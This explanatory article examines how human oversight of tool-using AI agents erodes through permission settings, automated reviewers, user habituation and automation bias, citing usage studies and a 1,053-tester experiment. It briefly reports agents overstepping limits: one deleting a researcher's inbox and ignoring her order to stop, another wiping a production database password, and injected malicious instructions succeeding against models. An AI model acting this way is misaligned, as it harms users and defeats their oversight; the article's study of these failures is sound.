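# Removing human oversight from AI assistants that act through many tools

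## Multi-tool assistants and the points where people oversee them

A multi-tool assistant is an AI system that works on a user's request by calling several connected services, such as mail, calendars, files, payments and code execution. Researchers and companies usually call these systems "AI agents". They are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A plain chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, but a multi-tool assistant sends the email or makes the payment itself, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

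Human oversight is a person's ability to watch, authorise, stop, correct or reverse what the assistant does. The European Union's AI Act treats it as a main safeguard for high-risk AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, in practice, almost all of the work of oversight falls on the user, who has to supervise the assistant while using it to get something done.

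Assistants of this kind are only a few years old. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services, including travel sites. In November 2024, Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to such services. Products that took on whole tasks arrived at around the same time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research. By July 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) described MCP as the standard way to connect agents to tools, and the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

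### One request, step by step

Marta, a hypothetical user, has connected an assistant to her mail, calendar, files and a payment service. She types "sort out my trip to Lisbon".

The language model can only produce text, so it cannot access her mailbox or bank account directly. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a single request to a connected service to read or change something. A tool call names a tool and fills in its arguments, for example "search mail" with the word "Lisbon". The application around the model, which engineers call the host, passes the call to the service and adds the answer to the text that the model works from. The model then uses everything so far to produce the next step, and the loop repeats until it produces a final message instead of another call.

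To handle Marta's request, the model might first plan to find the dates, check for clashes, book travel and tell the organisers. It searches her mail and finds an invitation to a conference from 14 to 16 May. It reads her calendar and finds a dentist's appointment on the 13th. It opens her employer's travel policy, which caps hotels at €180 a night. So far, every call has only read information. Then the model picks a €412 flight on the evening of the 13th, sends a call to the payment service, adds the flight to the calendar and emails the organisers to confirm.

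Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and Marta's six-word request did not specify most of it. She never said whether "sort out" included paying. If the assistant also cancelled the dentist appointment to make room for an earlier flight, that would be overreach, an action beyond what she asked for or authorised, even though it served her goal.

### How the Model Context Protocol connects the tools

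Without a shared standard, every assistant needs custom code for every service. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services would take 500 separate pieces of code. If each assistant and each service supports one shared format, sixty are enough. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the protocol to USB-C, a single plug that replaced many different cables.

The supplier of a service, such as the calendar company, runs an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions in the common format. The host contains a matching client, which first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the arguments it accepts. The host shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments, and the server carries out the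 action and returns a result.

The list of tools can change, so Marta's assistant may have tools on Friday that it lacked on Monday. The model also chooses tools largely by their descriptions. No central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully cover its effects, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026).

The current Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than a requirement (MUST). The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification used the same wording at launch, and both versions let host developers choose the form of user interaction. The maintainers also recommend that hosts show users the arguments of a call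 before sending it, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use, but a host can use the protocol without doing any of this.

Suppliers can also add a check, though a more limited one. A server can answer a call by requesting more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Marta's payment service could use this to hold the €412 until it receives a confirmation. The database company Supabase plans to use the mechanism to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The confirmation still reaches the server through the host, so the supplier depends on the host to ask a person.

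### Where a person can step in

Marta's first chance to oversee the assistant comes when she grants it access, before she makes any request. She can connect her calendar but not her bank, or let the assistant read mail but not send it. She won't have to monitor how it uses anything she withholds. Taking access back can be harder than giving it. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial assistants in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that a user who had let a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, read or delete files in a folder could not revoke that permission within the app.

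Next, Marta can review the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, has a plan mode in which the model researches and proposes changes but normally cannot edit anything until the user agrees. The prompt that asks for the user's agreement also offers to continue in a mode where a model, rather than the user, reviews the actions that follow. A plan also cannot include details that the assistant finds only while carrying it out. If Marta approves "Book a flight" on Monday morning, she does so without seeing the fare that the assistant will find ten minutes later.

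Asking for approval of single actions addresses that gap. The host stops before the payment call goes out and shows Marta the payee and the amount, which is her last chance to refuse without losing anything.

The user can also watch the assistant work and interrupt it. Many assistants display a trace, a running record of steps, tool calls and explanations. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers do not always monitor continuously. In a stage the study calls "Wait", they turn to other agents or unrelated activities, and may stop the run if they come back and something looks badly wrong. Interrupting works only if the user looks in time, and a payment takes only a second or so.

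Afterwards, Marta can check the result, and she or her employer can audit the logs. She may notice that the flight leaves before her dentist's appointment ends, but it is already booked, and she can get her money back only if the airline gives refunds. An audit happens even later and is mainly useful for finding patterns or, after a complaint, establishing what happened.

Two studies of software developers suggest that people do oversee agents at most of these points. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides oversight into control set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterward. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found the same range, from limits set in advance to later review. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of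 the task and the consequences of an action. The participants in both studies can read code and logs, which Marta probably cannot do, so she has less to go on at every point after the first.

### Permission settings

Four settings determine what happens when the assistant is about to act. Products combine them and give them different names. The examples here come from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

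| Setting | Who decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The user, before each action that could have consequences | Manual mode | Prompts that go to the user |
| Standing rule | The user or an administrator, in advance, for a whole class of actions | Allow, ask and deny rules | Rules that allow, prompt for or forbid types of command |
| Automated reviewer | A model or program, in place of a person | Auto mode | Auto-review |
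| Bypass mode | Nobody | `bypassPermissions` | Full access |

Under per-action approval, Marta would see separate prompts for the payment, the calendar entry and the email. Coding assistants reduce the number of prompts in various ways. Codex, for instance, runs commands inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, and in its usual configuration asks only when it needs to act outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation presents this as a remedy for approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated requests.

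With standing rules, Marta decides once. She could let the assistant read her calendar, forbid it to delete mail and require it to ask before spending money. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so if most of her rules are "ask", she is back to approving actions one by one. Rules can also accumulate by accident. A Claude Code prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again" next to plain "Yes", and choosing it turns one approval into a permission for later sessions in the same project.

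A standing rule can block an action that a model might take despite an instruction typed into the chat. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the model's input, and the model could fail to follow it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the application enforces permission rules outside the model, so a rule that forbids a tool blocks it whatever text the model produces. However, a rule that matches one form of a command can miss the same command written another way.

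An automated reviewer allows or blocks some or all of the requests that would otherwise interrupt the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who reviews the requests but not the boundary that triggers a review. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation shows that this setting has gone from an option to the default in some Claude Code sessions. As of November 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user, the organisation or the session's circumstances determine otherwise.

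In bypass mode, Claude Code runs actions without a permission check, with a few exceptions. It still blocks actions that a rule forbids, and it still prompts the user before running a command to erase their whole home folder, although a further setting removes that prompt too. Anthropic advises users to use this mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where the assistant cannot damage the main computer.

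### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, starting with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents, based on the user's role. As an operator (level 1), Marta plans the trip and asks the assistant for help with single steps. As a collaborator (level 2), she splits the work with it and can take over any part. As a consultant (level 3), she gives preferences and feedback while the assistant leads. As an approver (level 4), she hears from it only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her to approve a consequential action. As an observer (level 5), she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

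Their main argument is that developers choose the level of autonomy. A very capable model can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their scale to describe an agent's autonomy and ties higher levels to stricter controls. One limitation of the scale is that many current products do not have a single level. A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke, so the level describes a session, or part of one, more than the product.

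### Three jobs of oversight

When people say that a human should stay "in the loop", they may mean any of three jobs. The first is to catch errors, as when Marta notices that the flight clashes with her dentist appointment. The second is to authorise actions. The €412 is Marta's, so a purchase she never agreed to is wrong even if it contains no errors. The third is to make someone accountable, meaning identifiable as the party who must explain an outcome, repair it and bear its penalties. Mitchell and colleagues trace the first job, preventing harm, to aviation, and the second, authorising consequential acts, to the debate over autonomous weapons.

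The three jobs are easily separated, though a single click on "approve" appears to do them all at once. An automated reviewer might spot the clash more reliably than a tired user does. Its authority to approve the purchase is weaker, because it has to infer Marta's consent from "sort out my trip", and it cannot repay her. Bypass mode also separates the jobs. The first time a user starts an interactive session with it enabled, Claude Code shows a warning that asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. A user who accepts is meant to answer for actions that nobody examined or individually authorised.

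### Formal removal and hollow oversight

Formal removal happens when somebody switches human review off. Bypass mode is the clearest example. Auto mode also removes the person from most decisions, but puts a substitute in their place. Sometimes the developer makes the choice and the user has no say. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT, its chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting and did not let them approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, did not let them set any permissions for that browser. It freely opened services such as Gmail that needed permission in chat mode.

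Oversight can also fail because people approve prompts without examining them. Feng and colleagues raise this "rubber stamping" as an open problem for level 4, where an approver who has stopped reading gives the assistant roughly the freedom of level 5. Rubber stamping is hard to detect from outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but this could be because users are inattentive or because they are careful and the assistant mostly proposes harmless actions.

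Some designs make it unclear whether a person or a model approves an action. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. A tag in the browser's technical log recorded that the call required no approval. The setting suggested that a person would check, but a model was apparently making the decision. A draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since June 2026, but a user who saw that setting would have had no reason to look more closely.

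The two failures leave different evidence. An auditor who opens the settings can see that someone turned on bypass mode. If Marta pressed "Yes" on the payment without reading the amount, the log will show only that she approved it.

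## How users hand over control as they gain experience

People who keep using an assistant tend to stop approving its actions one by one. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and relate them to how much each person had used the product. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, they could see only separate tool calls. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the interactions instead of reading them themselves.

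People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude run without any manual approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic released its automated reviewer only in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), so in those sessions no model reviewed the actions that users had stopped reviewing.

The top of that curve represents heavy users. The study tracked accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, in which case experience explains less of the rise than the curve suggests.

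Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the change concerns a small number of very long turns.

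### Fading supervision or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic believes experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the assistant run and steps in when something needs correcting. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

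Other data fit this reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Schulz, writing for the code-editor company Cursor, describes a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users in which experienced developers wrote more plans before coding. That study defines experience as years of work rather than time with the tool, but it also links delegation to skill.

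Still, an interruption is weak evidence that someone was guarding against harm. Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting starts with supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The list has no separate item for stopping a dangerous or unauthorised action, though some of the corrections may have done so. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. On the API, Claude classified 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks as having a human involved, but only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

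Evidence from GitHub, where many programmers share and review code, suggests that scrutiny fades with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents from several suppliers in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

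Yu and colleagues think habituation, a dulling of attention through repetition, explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, better code would also give a careful reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved. The median time from a proposal to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers could have been reading more slowly, but more probably the queue was longer.

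Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Someone who checks requests less carefully can still interrupt an agent that goes off course, so both readings may be true of the same user. To tell how much protection remains, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions a watching user stops in time, which neither Anthropic's interruption counts nor the GitHub reviews measure.

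### What users' settings allow

Users' settings are firmer evidence that they are handing over control than their interruptions are, because settings determine whether an approval prompt appears. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

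Many of the rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows "python" permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who write rules.

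Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines very different choices, because one click on a harmless command counts as much as months in bypass mode. The clearest figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, though frequent users weigh more heavily in it because it counts sessions rather than people. Anthropic published all of these figures to support replacing manual approval, but they come from its records of what users did, which are better evidence than survey answers.

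The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may save their attention for larger decisions, or plans may deserve rejection more often.

### Other suppliers and people who do not program

OpenAI has seen similar workarounds in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that users frustrated by approval requests switch to Full Access, and that a "sizable minority" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while only three actions ended in a question to the user under Auto-review. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by text processed, ran under Auto-review.

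Users are also delegating larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long users' tasks would take a skilled human. In a sample of individual Codex accounts, the share of users who sent at least one task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. During one week in June, about a third of users outside OpenAI ran several agents at once. Inside the company, almost nine in ten did, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point. These numbers measure delegation rather than approval, but someone running five agents cannot watch each one closely.

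Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who can test code before they use it, but the number of other users is growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that since August 2025, when Codex was still mainly a programmer's tool, the number of non-developers using it has grown 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organisational accounts.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios about matters such as travel, health and banking, participants decided whether the assistant could share pieces of their data always, only this time, not this time or never. Almost all of them (95.1%) chose "always share" at least once.

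A participant could easily choose "always share" at least once across 20 scenarios, some of which included requests for data that the task did not need. In the scenarios that asked only for necessary data, 82.8% chose it at least once. It made up about a third of their decisions on necessary data, ranging from 22.2% in finance to 55.6% in entertainment, so people did distinguish between high and low stakes. They were worse at spotting excessive requests. When participants mistakenly thought that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much.

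Wu and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often were more willing to share data. The study measured people only once, with no real data at stake, so it does not show whether using AI made them more willing. People may also be more guarded about actions than about data. When Yan had people without software backgrounds set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

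### Why a sensible user stops checking

Suppose Marta's assistant takes 200 actions a day and she needs 15 seconds to read each request properly. Checking them all would take 50 minutes a day. If the typical mistake is a misfiled email that takes a minute to fix, checking would take more time than it saved even if the assistant made two such mistakes every day, so she could decide to stop without being lazy or naive.

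Her experience will seem to support the decision. Suppose the first 300 actions all went well. If every action has the same independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of 300 clean actions in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is almost exactly 1%. A higher error rate would make such a run even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives nearly the same bound for any reasonably long clean run by dividing 3 by the number of actions. Here, 3 ÷ 300 is 1%.

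The true error rate could be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But Marta cannot rule out a rate of 1% from her record, which took a day and a half to collect. At 200 actions a day, that rate would mean two errors daily on average. To lower the bound to one error a month, she would need 18,000 actions in a row without an error, which would take three months.

None of this matters much for misfiled emails, and the user is right to stop reading. But it does matter when she uses the same record to justify handing over everything else.

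### Where a clean record misleads

The calculation includes the number of errors but not their severity. If one action in 10,000 caused a loss of €50,000, Marta would have a 97% chance of seeing no such loss in her first 300 actions, so her record would look much the same whether or not the danger existed. Yet the average loss would be €5 per action, or €1,000 a day, which would easily justify 50 minutes of reading if she could recognise the bad action.

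In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Checking only the dangerous actions could take little effort. Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool calls on its API as irreversible, and at that rate one or two of 200 daily actions would need checking. But the broad Python rules and bypass mode remove the prompts for dangerous commands as well as harmless ones.

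A record also covers only the kind of work that produced it. Marta can learn almost nothing from three hundred successful calendar searches about how the assistant handles payments. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an engineer who enjoyed giving coding agents more and more permissions to see how productive they could become. Eventually he gave one access to his live cloud systems, and it "promptly wiped a production database password" and locked his network.

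Organisations can make the same mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people relax a safety rule, nothing goes wrong and the relaxed practice becomes normal. It is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI, where people could be encouraged to keep taking the same risk because no disaster has made headlines.

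The model behind an assistant can also change while the app looks the same. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that different models would read while working. Anthropic reports that, with permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its software. But even if the gap were much smaller, months of safe use with one model would be weak evidence that its replacement is safe.

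Finally, Marta can count only the errors she notices. She can miss silent errors, such as a meeting moved to the wrong Thursday, which trigger no warning and leave the result looking correct. If she would notice half of all errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 apparently clean actions is about 2% instead of 1%. If she would notice one in ten, the bound is about 10%, or 20 errors a day. Since she notices fewer errors when she checks less, her record will look cleaner after she stops checking, even if the assistant gets no better.

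### Time pressure and defaults

Users rarely do this arithmetic because they have a job to finish. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Having to approve requests also stops people from leaving a long task to run while they do something else. Employers also have a reason to reduce approvals. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have adopted it sooner and been more productive anyway. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

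Product defaults also shape behaviour. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file write and shell command, so everyone started with these prompts and had to change a setting to avoid them. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that day. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Anthropic justified the switch with safety tests, including an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

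The new default affects users differently depending on what they did before. Someone who used to read every request no longer sees most of them. Someone with a broad rule allowing Python commands now has those commands checked, because auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the commands to the automated reviewer. People who had chosen another default, including bypass mode, might see a single prompt to switch.

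On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans from the following week. The company has also merged its desktop agent with its ordinary chatbot (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*), so the change reaches people who have never programmed. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but they now have to remember to do so. People in the February study gave up approvals as they gained experience, whereas a new user now starts with a model handling most of them.

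## Why people approve harmful actions

Users who keep approval prompts on still approve harmful actions. Most of the research explaining why predates AI assistants. It comes from studies of flight simulators, computer security warnings and searches for hidden objects, so it applies to permission prompts only by analogy. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is more direct evidence, but it has other problems.

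### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

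The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who followed more of the wrong instructions tended to say that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task.

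Marta faces a similar situation when her assistant proposes a flight on the evening of the 13th. She would have to open her calendar to see the dentist's appointment, while the proposal is already in front of her with an approval button underneath. Expertise protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

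### Complacency

People also watch a process less closely when a machine usually watches it for them, which researchers call complacency. The same simulation measured this with six events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average. Students without it, who saw the same events on the same gauges and map, missed only 0.18. (Skitka counts these misses as automation bias too.)

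The aid still helped on average. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. They did better when the aid worked but much worse when it failed.

Permission systems that interrupt the user only for risky actions could have the same effect. If Marta's assistant asks about payments but not about calendar changes, she may come to assume that anything it doesn't ask about is fine.

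### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation can set in quickly, and it may explain why the GitHub reviewers approved more over time. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging to study habituation, because the brain's response to an image also weakens with repetition.

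People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *When information security depends on font size* cites evidence that habituation carries over between notifications that look alike. This is a problem for permission prompts because a request to delete a folder usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to list its contents.

Reading the prompt carefully may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code is in the script, so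 even an alert user who sees only that line can't tell whether it is safe or destructive.

### Misses when targets are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for target objects in images somewhat like baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Harmful tool calls presumably make up less than 1% of all tool calls.

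A searcher may miss a target because they are worse at telling targets from other objects (lower sensitivity) or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no significant effect on their sensitivity. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

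Some of these misses happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated Wolfe's experiment with 20 volunteers, who looked for tools among other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools. People with it initially missed 27%, but only 10% after their corrections. They had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too soon, as a user might click "Yes" a moment before taking in what the prompt says. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses to drifting attention, which a correction key would do less to fix.

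People do worse when the items they are looking for are even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

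These percentages don't transfer directly to permission prompts, which show one command rather than a cluttered suitcase. The laboratory studies may also exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and Marta doesn't get that feedback after each click.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested approval prompts before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

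The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

So the testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

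People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have become habituated within the first few prompts, and others may have been concentrating on the coding task or unable to judge the command. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in its chart caption. The difference matters because a person who cannot read shell commands would have little chance of knowing which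 ones to refuse.

People would probably do better with their own files. The testers had no project to lose, and a tester who assumed the workspace was disposable could sensibly have approved a command that would be reckless on their own computer. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which people responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less of the bias. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated searchers miss fewer rare targets. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

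Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product that won. The company doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Even if having something at stake tripled the human catch rate, it would reach only 41%, less than half of auto mode's. The result is good evidence that people clicking through prompts miss most of the obviously dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about actions that are wrong only because of what the user wanted. Anyone can see that erasing Marta's home folder is dangerous without knowing anything about her, but she knows better than any reviewer whether she meant the assistant to spend €412.

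### How much harm gets through

The expected number of harmful actions that a reviewer fails to stop is

N × q × (1 − c)

where N is the number of actions reviewed, q is the share of them that are harmful and c is the catch rate. Suppose that an assistant takes 10,000 actions and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. (Nobody has measured q for everyday use, so this is only an assumption.) There are then 10 harmful actions. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, 10 × 0.864, or about 8.6, get through. With auto mode's 89%, about 1.1 do.

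Like the bound on Marta's error rate, the formula does not account for severity. It also covers only actions that someone reviews. If a standing rule or bypass mode lets an action run without an approval prompt, the user's catch rate for that action is zero.

The value of c may also depend on q. If 1% of the 10,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who caught 92% of them, the higher catch rate from *Airport Scanner*, would miss 8. If the supplier then made the assistant ten times safer, there would be only 10 harmful actions, but a reviewer whose catch rate fell to the game's lower figure of 27% would miss 7.3. Nearly all of the improvement would be lost because the reviewer had stopped expecting harmful actions. The game's percentages refer to single kinds of item rather than to all illegal items together, so a real user's attention might not fall so steeply. But a supplier cannot assume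 that reviewers will stay as alert when the assistant becomes safer.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve them reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably harmless.

The approval rate alone can't show how well reviewers catch harmful actions. Under the same assumption that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those 10 would approve 99.9% of actions. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions and refused nothing else would approve about 99.99%. The two rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the second reviewer lets most of the harmful actions through.

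A rejection rate of 3% is thirty times the assumed rate of harmful actions, so most of those rejections must have had other causes, such as the user preferring a different approach. To measure users' attention, a supplier needs to know how they respond when an action is harmful. This is why the swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment is much more informative than the approval rate.

### Why users reject more plans than actions

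Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, possibly because they scrutinise plans more, as Anthropic suggests. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, while deciding what to do, whereas they get dozens of permission requests while doing something else.

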